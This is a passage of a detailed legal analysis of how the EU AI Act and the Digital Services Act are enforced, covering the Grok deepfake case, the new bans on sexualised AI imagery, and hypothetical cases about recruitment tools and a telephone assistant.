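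The consent rule therefore delays the AI Office more than it protects the company from investigation. It also does not apply to public material, so the AI Office, like anyone else, can read X's published risk reports or type a prompt into Grok.

### Two fines for the same conduct

A tool that makes abusive images could break the platform law because X failed to reduce a serious risk, and the AI Act because the system lacked safeguards. The principle of *ne bis in idem* protects a company from being punished twice for the same thing.

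Recital 32 does not forbid parallel proceedings. Under it, the authorities should exchange views regularly and take account of earlier fines on the same provider for the same conduct, so that the total is proportionate. The Court of Justice took a similar approach in *bpost* (2022), where it accepted two sets of proceedings under certain conditions, including coordination between the authorities and a proportionate overall penalty.

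The protection applies only if the earlier fine comes from a final decision, so a fine that is still open to challenge may not count yet. The recital also refers to "the same provider", but the company that runs a platform and the company that develops its assistant may be separate legal persons. It would be odd to ignore the first fine for that reason if both companies belong to one undertaking, but the recital does not settle the point.

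The conduct must also be the same for an earlier fine to reduce a later one. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the Commission has already fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. That fine was for breaches of transparency rules, so it would not reduce a later one for Grok's images.

### What the two new bans require

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, as the EU's 2011 directive on the subject defines it. Consent is no defence to this second ban, and the only exception is for conduct that national law treats as rightful, such as certain police work. Recital 13 of the Omnibus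 gives testing a system's safeguards as another example, but a company would need to check the law of the country concerned before running such tests.

The Act bans any system intended to make such material. It bans a general tool such as Grok only if two conditions hold. First, the system's design or functions make the prohibited output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification. Second, the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that output reliably and to correct misuse that it observes or others report.

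So a general image generator does not become illegal because one user once got past its filters. The result has to be repeatable, and the safeguards have to be inadequate. Recital 12 lists possible measures, including:

- removing harmful material from training data and training the model to refuse
- filtering requests and finished images
- restricting certain uses and detecting abuse
- giving people a way to report images and acting on their reports.

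A provider does not have to adopt all of these measures, but those it adopts must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. This standard is demanding for a company that runs the tool on its own servers, because it can see how people get around its filters and can change the filters. Under Recital 12, what is reasonable may differ for an open-source system, whose developer has less control after release.

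The ban on intimate material has limits that matter for Grok. It does not cover cartoonish images, or realistic pictures of partly undressed adults that show no intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. It therefore does not cover an edit that puts a colleague in a bikini without her consent, though such an edit may be degrading and may break other laws. The ban also does not cover edits to an existing intimate image that leave the exposure unchanged, such as a new background. This exception for edits does not apply to the ban on child sexual abuse material.

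Most of the X users who typed the requests would be outside the AI Act, because private use does not make someone a deployer. Criminal law still applies to them, and victims can still seek remedies under national law.

The Commission has not finished its guidance. It opened a consultation on draft guidelines the day the bans took effect, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), and will accept comments until 8 January 2027. In the meantime, providers must decide what counts as adequate.

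### Who enforces the bans

National market surveillance authorities are the primary enforcers for the typical "nudification" app, a small product with a single purpose, but not for a tool such as Grok. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) describes them as the primary enforcers, which is accurate only for the first kind of product.

| Tool | Who enforces the ban against its provider | Role of the Digital Services Act |
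|---|---|---|
| Grok inside X | AI Office | X must assess and reduce the risks |
| A standalone app from the company that made its general-purpose model | AI Office | Depends on whether the app is part of, or related to, a designated service |
| Another company's image editor built into a very large platform | AI Office | The platform must assess and reduce the risks |
| A small nudification app built on another company's model | National authority | A very large app store or social network must address the risks of carrying or advertising it |

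A small nudification app is unlikely to meet either test for the AI Office's competence. An image model that can only undress people is probably not general-purpose, and someone who adapts an open model made by others does not normally count as its developer.

This leaves the more numerous and more evasive products to the least prepared authorities. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The AI Office cannot step in for a missing national authority, because its competence depends on the type of system, not on whether a member state has met its obligations. An authority in another country where the app is available can act, but mainly to protect its own market.

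Kitson reports that Michael McNamara, one of the two members who led the Parliament's work on the law, said the ban would stop the images "at source". On 3 December, one day after the ban began, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) found nine of the ten most popular nudification websites still accessible in the EU. This was too soon to judge enforcement, but it shows that those nine sites had not withdrawn on their own.

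Fines may not persuade small companies or operators outside the EU. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that a small company's fine is capped at the lower of €35 million and 7% of turnover. An app with a turnover of €1 million therefore risks at most €70,000, and an operator outside the EU may not pay at all. Blocking is probably more useful. The Market Surveillance Regulation lets national authorities order the removal of online content that presents a serious risk if no other effective means exists, and have access to it restricted if the operator ignores the order.

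Regulators can also act against small apps through large platforms, which the apps need to find customers. *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports that on the day the ban began, the Commission demanded information from Apple, Google and Meta about how they keep sexualised deepfake apps from spreading on their services. These requests concern the companies' conduct as distributors, which the Digital Services Act covers, and do not suggest that the AI Office has taken over supervision of the apps.

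Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* notes that the platform law can reach Grok because X built it into its service, but does not reach a nudification app outside any covered service. Vergnolle is more sceptical and asks whether the EU needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the existing ones. Her objection is fair for Grok, since the platform law already required X to deal with the risk, but weaker for independent apps, whose makers had no comparable duty under that law.

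### The Grok proceedings in December 2026

The Commission opened its Digital Services Act investigation of Grok on X in January 2026. On 3 December, Vergnolle still treated the outcome as open, so the Commission had not yet ruled on whether X broke that law by leaving Grok out of its risk assessments or by failing to reduce the risks.

Such cases can take years. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings on scam advertisements more than two and a half years later. Meta can now inspect the file and reply before the Commission chooses whether to adopt a final decision, which could include a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. At that pace, the Grok investigation would not reach preliminary findings until the second half of 2028, although the seriousness of the images is a reason to move faster.

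The Grok investigation is separate from an earlier case in which the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency rules. dpa-AFX's *EU-Verfahren* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission provisionally accepted changes X had proposed after that fine. X is also challenging the fine, with support from the US government. Any decision against X is therefore likely to face a legal challenge and political pressure from Washington, which Vergnolle also describes.

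The AI Office has taken no publicly known action against Grok under the AI Act. This is unsurprising, because by early December the ban had been in force for only a few days, and it does not apply to images made almost a year earlier. The Digital Services Act remains the Commission's main instrument for addressing the original scandal. To enforce the ban, the AI Office would have to show that Grok's safeguards were inadequate on or after 2 December. It could also check whether Grok's images carry the required machine-readable mark, which is easier to test.

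The AI Office may be investigating a company without the public knowing. It must notify the company when it opens an investigation, but Article 75d requires it to publish only later decisions, such as those that make commitments binding or establish a breach.

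## A recruitment tool built on another company's model

In this invented case, an Estonian software firm with 300 employees licenses a general-purpose model from an American laboratory. It uses the model to build a tool that reads CVs and scores and ranks the applicants, then sells the tool under its own name to a Spanish hotel chain. The firm is the tool's provider and the hotel chain is its deployer.

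Recruitment is one of the Annex III uses, so the tool becomes a high-risk system when the rules for that category start to apply on 2 December 2027. A simpler product might be exempt under Article 6(3), which covers Annex III systems that only perform a narrow or preparatory task and pose no significant risk. CMS cites an example from the Commission's draft guidelines, a system that files incoming CVs in a searchable database. CMS also counts pre-sorting applications for a human evaluator as preparatory. The firm behind the tool should be wary of relying on the exemption, because under the same article an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, and it is hard to rank applicants by suitability without profiling them.

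### Why national authorities supervise both companies

The software firm does not belong to the laboratory's undertaking, so the tool fails the test in Article 75(1)(a). The tool is not part of a very large platform either, so national authorities supervise the firm. They also supervise the hotel chain, which is an independent deployer.

The AI Office would take over if the firm retrained the model so heavily that the firm became the provider of a new general-purpose model, because one company would then have developed both the model and the system. Under the indicative threshold in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the modification must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Training on a few hundred thousand old CVs uses far less than that.

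Each government chooses which of its authorities handles recruitment systems. A bank that buys the tool to hire cashiers would normally deal with that authority too, rather than its financial supervisor, because hiring is not a financial service.

The Estonian and Spanish authorities can both examine the tool, since each protects its own market. Under Article 79, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, an authority that sees a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate the system. If the Spanish authority finds a breach, it orders the firm to correct it, normally within 15 working days. If the firm does not, the authority can restrict or withdraw the tool in Spain, and must notify the Commission and the other member states. The measure counts as justified if nobody objects within three months, or within 30 days for a prohibited practice. If another authority objects, or the Commission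 considers the measure contrary to EU law, the Commission decides whether it is justified.

So a firm of 300 people may have to answer to 27 authorities, while a large laboratory selling its own assistant answers to one.

### An employer that uses a laboratory's own assistant

The hotel chain could let its recruiters use Claude or ChatGPT instead of the tool. The AI Office supervises the assistant's provider, but national authorities would still supervise the chain, because it does not belong to the same undertaking as the provider.

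The Spanish authority could examine how the chain trained its recruiters and what it told them to do with the assistant. If the fault lay in the assistant itself, the authority would have to ask the AI Office to act, because it could not enforce the Act against the assistant's provider. Although the assistant has a single European supervisor, the chain may deal with six authorities over its use if it has hotels in six countries.

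### How an employer becomes a provider

CMS uses Microsoft's Copilot to illustrate the boundary between deployer and provider. If a recruiter uses it to translate or summarise CVs but judges each candidate personally, the employer is a deployer. If the recruiting team uses Copilot Studio to build an agent that scores, ranks and shortlists candidates, the employer may become the provider of a high-risk system.

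Under Article 25(1), the hotel chain would become a provider if it did any of the following:

- put its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently
- substantially modified a high-risk system, for example by retraining the CV tool on its own past hiring decisions in a way that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance
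- changed the purpose of an ordinary system so that it became high-risk, as in the Copilot Studio example.

The chain would then have to manage the system's risks, write its technical documentation, run a quality management system, register the system and assess its conformity, which for recruitment systems it could do without an outside body. The maximum fine would not rise, because breaches of provider and deployer duties both carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But the chain could be fined for breaching many more duties, several of which require knowledge that only the original developer has.

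For that reason, the amended Article 25(2) obliges the original provider to help by supplying enough documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted technical access for testing. This obligation does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, which a laboratory can do in its terms of use. An employer that builds a ranking agent anyway takes on all the provider's duties and has no right to help under Article 25(2). This exception may matter more to an employer than the rule, but neither A&O Shearman's July checklist nor the summary in DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) mentions it.

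A change of provider can also change who supervises the system. Once the employer becomes the provider of a ranking agent built from a laboratory's assistant, the laboratory is no longer the provider of that specific system "for the purposes of this Regulation". This includes Article 75, so a national authority should supervise the agent, while the AI Office continues to supervise the assistant.

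It is less clear how much an employer must do to change a system's purpose. A recruiter who pastes ten CVs into an assistant and asks for a ranking has put it to a high-risk use, but has arguably not modified anything. The AI Office is preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain and on substantial modification, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) from the Brussels think tank CERRE. There is still time to settle the point, because the Omnibus postponed Article 25 to December 2027 for recruitment systems.

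### What an authority can demand from the software firm

In 2028, an applicant in Seville suspects that the tool marks down women who have taken career breaks. She complains to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, which allows anyone with grounds to suspect a breach to do so.

Article 74(12) gives the authority full access to the tool's documentation and to the data sets the firm used to train, validate and test it, as far as the authority needs them for its task. Here that would include the sample CVs, any past hiring decisions used to adapt the model, and the results of the firm's checks for bias. The firm may have to provide remote access through a programming interface, with security safeguards.

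The authority can also test the product. The Market Surveillance Regulation lets it obtain samples under a cover identity, and Article 74(5) of the AI Act lets it do so remotely. The authority could open an account as an ordinary customer and submit pairs of CVs that are identical except that one includes a two-year career break.

Under Article 74(13), the authority can obtain the source code only if it makes a reasoned request, needs the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and tests and checks based on the firm's data and documents have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. The code would show what instructions the firm gives the model and how the firm turns the model's answers into scores. It might not explain why the model rates a career break poorly, because that behaviour comes from the model's parameters, which the laboratory controls.

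The firm might instead have classified its tool as exempt under Article 6(3). The authority can review that classification under Article 80, and a firm that misclassified its tool to avoid the requirements faces a fine. The Omnibus makes such cases slightly harder to spot. As CMS explains, providers of exempt systems must still register them in the EU database, but no longer have to publish their reasons for claiming the exemption. They must keep a written assessment and give it to any authority that requests it.

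### When the missing facts are with the laboratory

The Spanish authority may find that the firm has handed over everything it has and that the cause still lies in the model. The Commission alone enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so the authority has no power of its own to enforce them against the laboratory. Article 75(3) gives it an indirect route:

1. The authority makes all appropriate efforts to obtain the information itself, for instance by asking the firm and the laboratory.
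2. If it still cannot conclude its investigation of the high-risk system, it sends the AI Office a reasoned request.
3. The AI Office supplies the information it considers relevant to whether the system complies, without delay and within 30 days at most.
4. The authority keeps the information confidential.

The third step is the weak point because the AI Office decides what is relevant. If it sends only a summary of the laboratory's bias tests, Article 75(3) gives the authority no way to insist on the full results. The deadline is realistic for documents that the AI Office already holds, but very short if it must first demand them from a laboratory that objects. Article 75(3) also sets no consequence for missing the deadline.

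Under Article 88(2), the authority can separately ask the Commission to use its powers over the model if this is necessary and proportionate, but the provision sets no deadline. Model makers must already give documentation to the companies that build on their models, and under Article 89(2) the software firm can lodge a reasoned complaint if it believes the model maker has broken the Act.

Articles 74(12), 74(13) and 75(3) all concern high-risk systems, so they probably have little effect on recruitment tools before December 2027. Until then, an authority that wants information must rely mainly on its general powers under the Market Surveillance Regulation.

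### General-purpose assistants with a high-risk use

Article 75(2) covers general-purpose AI systems that a deployer can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose. It doesn't cover the CV tool, which has a single purpose. Copilot is a better example because CMS classes it as a general-purpose system, and an employer could ask it to rank candidates without building anything.

A national authority that has sufficient reason to think such a system breaks the Act must cooperate with the AI Office in evaluating it. It must also inform the other national authorities and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states coordinate their work on the Act. If Copilot runs on an OpenAI model, and Microsoft and OpenAI are separate undertakings, the national authority keeps jurisdiction over the case and works with the AI Office, which knows the model.

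Article 75(2) has no rule for who prevails if the national authority and the AI Office disagree. The national authority's view should prevail because the decision is its own, although overruling the AI Office, which supervises the model, would be awkward. Article 75(2) now adds little for an assistant such as ChatGPT, because the AI Office already supervises the system alone.

### The contract between the firm and the laboratory

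A good contract would spare the software firm much of this trouble. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in writing the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The EU added AI models by name to the list of supplies the agreement must cover.

The exemption for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. A firm that downloads an open model therefore seems to need a written agreement with its developer, who may not know that the firm exists. A standard open-source licence is a written document, but it rarely obliges the developer to provide technical help. The Omnibus does not solve this problem.

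DLA Piper warns that a company cannot solve compliance internally if its system depends on outside suppliers. It recommends contract terms on:

- documentation, logging and known failure modes
- testing and audit rights
- model updates and other changes
- cybersecurity and support after incidents
- help with regulatory assessments.

A&O Shearman advises companies to include the new cooperation duties in reseller and integration agreements as well.

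This is sound advice, but a firm of 300 people can seldom negotiate such terms with a large laboratory. New point (da) in Article 99 may help, because it allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for providers and other operators that breach Article 25(2) or (4). The laboratory counts as a provider because it makes a model, so it too has a reason to sign. A company that only sells training data may not be covered, since it is probably neither a provider nor another kind of operator.

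A national authority could probably impose this fine on the laboratory, because the duty to sign is in the chapter on high-risk systems and the Commission's exclusive power over model makers covers only the chapter on models. The AI Office may also publish voluntary template terms for supply contracts, which small firms could propose when negotiating with a laboratory.

### Warnings and lower fines

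Member states write the detailed rules on penalties for companies under national supervision. The original Article 99(1) let them provide for warnings and non-monetary measures. The new version adds administrative fines to that list and refers to "any infringement" of the Act. This matters for duties such as AI literacy, for which Article 99 sets no specific maximum fine. If the hotel chain did nothing to train its recruiters, the Spanish authority could respond with a warning or a fine, depending on Spanish law.

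The software firm also benefits from the new Article 99(6a), which caps fines at the lower of a fixed amount and a percentage of turnover, because with 300 employees it can qualify as a small mid-cap. With a turnover of €60 million, it risks at most €1.8 million for most breaches instead of €15 million. For prohibited practices, the higher of the two figures still applies to small mid-caps. CMS interprets this exception as a deliberate signal that even smaller companies face the full consequences of the most serious violations.

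### What binds the employer now

Employment lawyers have explained through much of 2026 that the delay covers only some of an employer's duties. *Workplace AI* (Komsitsky, Whinder and Hill Smith, 2026) says the delay applies to "aspects" of the Act, and Ogletree Deakins (2026) stresses that it is not a repeal. The table shows the hotel chain's position as a deployer of the CV tool.

| Duty | Applies from | Who enforces it |
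|---|---|---|
| Take measures to support recruiters' AI literacy (Article 4) | Now | National AI Act authority |
| Do not use AI to infer emotions at work from biometric data, with narrow medical and safety exceptions (Article 5) | Now | National AI Act authority |
| Respect the limits on solely automated decisions (Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law) | Now | Data protection authority |
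| Inform staff representatives about algorithms, where national law requires it | Now | National labour authorities and courts |
| Follow the tool's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 | National AI Act authority |
| Tell applicants that the tool helps to make decisions about them (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 | National AI Act authority |
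| Explain the tool's role to an applicant whom a decision seriously affects (Article 86) | In effect, 2 December 2027 | National AI Act authority |

The ban on emotion recognition could affect a video interview add-on, but not a tool that only reads CVs. Pillsbury's *AI Workforce Regulation* advises employers that use video-interview analytics to check whether the law permits the tool at all. The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices apply the ban to job candidates as well as staff.

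Data protection law is the more pressing constraint on the CV tool. Morgan Lewis' *Changes to EU AI Act Deadlines* (2026) cites Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they significantly affect a person. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. If the chain automatically rejects everyone below a certain score, it may already be breaking that law, regardless of when the AI Act's rules take effect.

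Cuatrecasas' *The Digital Omnibus on AI* also lists duties to give information about algorithms among those already in force. In Spain, employers must tell works councils about the parameters and rules of algorithms that affect access to jobs.

The software firm also has duties now. If its tool writes a paragraph about each applicant, the firm must generally mark that text as AI-generated. CMS warns that a company that builds on another company's model must itself comply, even if the model's maker already does.

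Some high-risk duties may not apply to the companies in the chain even in December 2027, because the exemption for systems already on the market (Article 111(2)) covers deployers as well as providers. CMS reads the exemption the same way.

For a tool built on a licensed model, this protection depends on the laboratory. When the laboratory retires the model, the firm has to move its tool to a new one. If the move counts as a significant change, the laboratory's schedule determines when the full rules start to bind both the firm and its customer. For a public employer, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 in any case.

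### Law firms' advice to employers

Wilson Sonsini's advice to determine one's role separately for each system also applies to employers. The hotel chain's role will depend more on what its recruiters build with the software it buys than on the software itself. An inventory of only purchased software would miss a ranking agent that the recruiting team built in an afternoon.

White & Case advises companies to keep records of the steps they take to support AI literacy. The advice is easy to follow, and under the softened duty such records would be the employer's best evidence. CMS recommends acceptable-use policies and a list of approved tools, so that an employer can show it controlled what its staff used. It also advises deployers to require by contract that the systems they buy mark generated content properly.

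Cooley warns businesses not to stop planning for compliance, partly because enforcement bodies are "already operational". Some national authorities are less ready than the AI Office, but a company that sells or hires across borders cannot assume it will deal only with the slowest authority.

Most published advice on contracts covers the agreement between a system's provider and its suppliers, but the employer's purchase contract needs the same care. The hotel chain should ask the software firm for advance notice of changes to the underlying model, and for a clear statement of which adjustments the chain can make without becoming the provider. If the chain wants to put its own brand on the tool, the contract should also require the firm to keep performing the provider's duties.

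## A national authority that suspects a company under the AI Office's supervision

Germany's main market surveillance authority for AI is the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications and energy. It took on the role on 29 July 2026, when a national law implementing the AI Act entered into force, according to Schäfer's *Bundesnetzagentur* (2026). Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring* reports that the agency is also the country's central body for complaints about breaches of the Act.

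In this hypothetical case, an American company with its European office in Dublin sells an assistant that phones restaurants, garages and doctors' surgeries to make appointments for its users. The company trained the underlying general-purpose model itself. In October 2026, receptionists in Hamburg complain to the agency that nobody told them they were talking to a machine. If the receptionists are right, the company is probably breaking its transparency duty under Article 50. But because it made both the model and the system, only the AI Office may enforce that duty against it.

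### What a complaint can achieve

Article 85 lets the receptionists complain to the relevant market surveillance authority even though they never chose to use the assistant. The authority must take complaints into account in its work and handle them under its own procedures, but it does not have to give the complainant a decision or an answer by a fixed date. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a complainant who hears nothing for three months can go to court.

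The AI Office is the relevant authority for this assistant. Article 75a confirms that the Office may use its powers after receiving a complaint under Article 85, so the receptionists could have complained to it directly. But most people do not know who trained the model behind a telephone assistant, and will complain to an authority in their own country. The Act has no rule on forwarding a complaint that reaches the wrong authority. The agency can pass the receptionists' letters on to the AI Office, or take up the matter itself and ask the Office to act.

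The Omnibus gives a national authority two ways to ask, with different conditions.

| Route to the AI Office | Grounds needed | Channel | Answer due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint by anyone (Article 85) | Grounds to consider that there is a breach | Direct | No deadline |
| Simple request by an authority (Article 75a(2)) | Reason to suspect a breach | None prescribed | No deadline |
| Reasoned request by an authority (Article 75(2a)) | "Well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach | The country's single point of contact | Within four months |

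The simple request closely resembles Article 65 of the Digital Services Act, which lets a national regulator ask the Commission to assess a very large platform, and the drafters probably took it from there. The legislators do not explain why the AI Act needs both kinds of request. An authority that wants an answer should name Article 75(2a) in its letter, because the AI Office could otherwise treat it as a simple request.

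### Preparing a reasoned request

A reasoned request must include at least:

- the name of the provider or deployer
- the relevant facts, the provisions that the company has allegedly broken and the reasons for suspecting it, with a description of any negative effects
- the name of the authority making the request.

The threshold is high for a mere request that another authority look into something. The AI Office itself needs "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach to open an investigation, and it can demand information before that. On a literal reading, the national authority may need better evidence to make its request than the AI Office needs to open the investigation.

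The agency also has fewer means of getting that evidence. It cannot use its powers under the Act to make the American company hand over call scripts or design documents. It can collect complaints, read the company's public instructions and probably try out the assistant as any customer could. Its best source may be another business that uses the assistant, such as a German hotel group that rings its guests with it. The group would be an independent deployer, which the agency supervises. While checking the group's own compliance, the agency might learn that the assistant has a setting that turns off the announcement, which would be strong evidence against the provider.

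The receptionists may worry that the company will learn who complained. Under Article 75d, the company's right to see the case file does not cover correspondence between the AI Office and national authorities, so the agency's letter is protected. Statements attached to the letter are less clearly protected, because the AI Office may disclose whatever it needs to prove a breach. The Commission has drafted more detailed procedural rules. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (November 2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, broadly supports the safeguards in those rules but asks for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information.

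The finished request goes through the single point of contact. Under Article 70(2), this is one of the country's own market surveillance authorities, so the step may be a formality for a country's main authority. It matters more in Ireland, where the government designated some 15 authorities (Euronews, 2025) and a financial or media regulator has to send its request through another body. Article 75(2a) sets no time limit for forwarding the request and does not make clear whether the contact point may refuse. Because the contact point's function is to transmit requests, it should probably check only that they are complete.

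### The AI Office's answer

The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request. The phrase also appears in telecommunications law, which requires the Federal Network Agency to take utmost account of the Commission's comments on its draft decisions. There, an authority must consider the comments seriously but may still depart from them. The phrase presumably means the same here.

The AI Office must reply without undue delay and within four months. If it received the request on 1 December 2026, its reply would be due by 1 April 2027. In that reply, it need only say whether it intends to use its powers or give its reasons for not doing so. There is no deadline for finishing an investigation, and the assistant can keep making calls in the meantime.

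If the AI Office takes the case, it must periodically inform the contact point about major developments and the outcome, without disclosing confidential information. Recital 34 lists opening proceedings, imposing a fine, and withdrawing or recalling the system as examples of such developments. The agency must assist the AI Office "in accordance with paragraph 1a". The reference to paragraph 1a is a drafting error, because that paragraph concerns reports of serious incidents and the duty to assist is in paragraph 1b. The error should have no practical effect, since paragraph 1b applies anyway.

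### If the answer is no

The national authority cannot take over a case that the AI Office declines, because the Office keeps its exclusive competence even when it decides not to act. Article 75 also has no emergency exception like the one in the GDPR, which lets a data protection authority that is not in charge of a case urgently impose measures in its own country for up to three months.

A refusal still leaves the agency with several options:

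- It can send a new request with better evidence. Nothing in Article 75 limits the number of requests.
- It can raise the matter in the European Artificial Intelligence Board. The Board might persuade the AI Office but could not overrule it, because its tasks are limited to advice and coordination, as Marcelin notes.
- It can enforce the Act against independent deployers such as the hotel group, though only for their own duties.
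- It can use other laws. The agency also polices nuisance calls under German telecommunications law, so it could act if the assistant rang one surgery forty times a day.

Data protection law may be the most useful of these other laws, because the calls involve people's voices and appointments. Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen*, a German article for businesses, argues that data protection authorities usually matter more than the Federal Network Agency to companies that use AI. In this case, though, the Irish data protection authority would probably take the lead because the company's European office is in Dublin. The GDPR leaves enforcement to national authorities, which it coordinates in cross-border cases, whereas Article 75 takes the case away from them.

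The German government could also go to the Court of Justice, because the EU treaties let member states challenge both the Commission's acts and its failure to act. A case over a missed four-month deadline would be easier to win than one over a refusal with reasons. Such a refusal would be hard to overturn, because under Article 75a the AI Office "may" open an investigation but doesn't have to.

The AI Office could refuse because it lacks staff. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism of the Commission over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. It is uncertain whether the AI Office could rely on a lack of staff as a reason. It has discretion over its priorities, but if it replied without addressing the agency's evidence, it would hardly be taking utmost account of that evidence. The public may not learn of a refusal, because the AI Office must issue and publish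 a decision when it closes a case without finding a breach, but not when it declines to open one.

### What the agency must do for the AI Office

Under paragraph 1b, every authority involved in applying the Act must actively cooperate with the AI Office and give it the help it needs, including during inspections. To do this, the agency can use its powers under the AI Act and the Market Surveillance Regulation, as far as the task requires and in line with national procedures. So the agency may be able to demand documents about the telephone assistant when the AI Office needs its help, but it could not do so to prepare its own request.

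Paragraph 1c covers public bodies. Suppose Hamburg's housing office uses the assistant to rearrange appointments with tenants and keeps recordings of the calls. If the AI Office wants the recordings as evidence, the relevant German authority must help it get access, because a public authority holds the data. The paragraph does not settle whether the AI Office may proceed without that help. It probably may, because the legislators wrote the paragraph as a duty to help, not as a right to refuse. A city that objected to handing over its residents' data might argue the opposite.

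Under Article 75a(5), the AI Office can ask the agency to carry out an investigation, an inspection or other fact-finding in Germany on its behalf. The agency's officials act under German law, not the rules for the AI Office's own inspections. They might reach the company's call records sooner than the AI Office would if the company kept them at a German subsidiary.

Under the provision, the agency "may" carry out the work, whereas in EU competition law national authorities "shall" undertake the inspections the Commission requests. The difference suggests that the agency can decline, for instance if it has no staff available. But the general duty in paragraph 1b includes help with inspections, so the agency would need a good reason to refuse.

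### What the agency learns about the case

The AI Office must keep national authorities informed, but it does not always have to inform the authority that raised the problem. Several of these duties depend on where the company or its legal representative is located, which in this case is Ireland.

| Step by the AI Office | Authority informed | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| It requests information from the company | Irish authority, which receives a copy | Article 75a(3) |
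| It is about to inspect the company | Irish authority, in advance | Article 75a(4) |
| A case that Germany requested reaches a major stage | German contact point | Article 75(2a) |
| It intends to ban or restrict the assistant, or have it withdrawn or recalled | The authority for each market concerned | Article 75(1d) |

The notice in the last row gives the agency time to warn public bodies that depend on the assistant and to prepare for questions from businesses. It gives the agency no veto, and the AI Office does not have to wait for a reply. The AI Office does not have to give this notice before it imposes a fine or accepts commitments. Paragraph 1d also requires the AI Office to consult the authorities "where appropriate" on any matter of enforcement, which leaves the choice largely to the Office.

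The agency can get more direct access to the evidence by lending staff. Under Article 75a(7), the AI Office may appoint experts and investigators from national authorities if those authorities agree. Information obtained this way must go to the relevant national authorities. Lending staff may be more useful than periodic updates for an agency that knows how telephone networks work.

### Documents for equality and data protection bodies

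Suppose the company also sells employers a version of the assistant that interviews job applicants by telephone. In 2028, after the high-risk rules for recruitment have begun to apply, a German equality body suspects that the assistant gives lower scores to people with foreign accents. The equality body wants the company's technical documentation and bias tests.

Under the original Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights could demand documentation kept under the Act and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Under the amended version, they make their requests through that authority. The authority must give them access to the documents they need for their work and, where necessary, obtain those documents from the provider or deployer without undue delay. The authority and these bodies must also assist each other.

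The change has some advantages. Germany has 20 bodies on the Commission's list of fundamental rights authorities, and a company may prefer dealing with one experienced authority to dealing with all 20 separately. An equality body gains a partner with technical knowledge and stronger powers. The new text also no longer limits the right to request documentation to the high-risk uses in Annex III, although most of the documentation worth requesting will still come from high-risk systems.

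The objection is that an independent body now depends on another authority to obtain evidence. A slow authority can delay a discrimination case, and Article 77 does not set a deadline in days. The legislators reply in Recital 36 that the article does not limit these bodies' powers under other laws to demand information directly from companies. This is a good answer for data protection authorities, which have strong powers under the GDPR, but a less complete one for equality bodies, whose powers have varied widely between countries. A 2024 EU directive gave member states until June 2026 to provide equality bodies with effective access to information about suspected discrimination, but the extent of that access depends on each country's law.

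#### When the supervisor is the AI Office

Article 77 refers to "the relevant market surveillance authority" and does not mention the AI Office. For the interview product, the national authority is poorly suited to that role, because it cannot itself demand the provider's documents and Article 75 gives it no general right to obtain them from the AI Office. The 30-day procedure for information about a model is for the authority's own investigations of high-risk systems, not for requests from equality bodies.

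The better reading is that the equality body can write directly to the AI Office. Article 75a gives the Office the powers of a market surveillance authority under the section of the Act that contains Article 77, and Recital 33 gives it the "same role and responsibility". It would be odd if the Office received the powers without the duty to share documents. Still, the duty rests partly on a recital, and a short addition to Article 77 would have removed the doubt.

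The equality body might then need to make two requests, one to the AI Office for the provider's documentation and one to the German authority, which would obtain the logs and instructions that the employer holds as an independent deployer.

The purpose limit in Article 75a(8) could restrict how the equality body uses the documents, because the body enforces discrimination law rather than the AI Act. The company could argue that the body may read the bias tests but not rely on them in a discrimination claim. The body could reply that Article 77 is part of the AI Act and exists to help such bodies fulfil their own mandates. The body's argument seems stronger, because access to the documents would otherwise be of little use, but no court has decided the point.

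### Which countries can use the procedure

The March 2026 count of eight contact points included three that were not yet final. In April 2026, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed those of Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain as still awaiting formal adoption at home. The other five were those of Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania.

The Future of Life Institute published a fuller count on 17 June 2026. The institute classes a country as "clear" if it has designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the outside assessors of high-risk systems.

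| Status on 17 June 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
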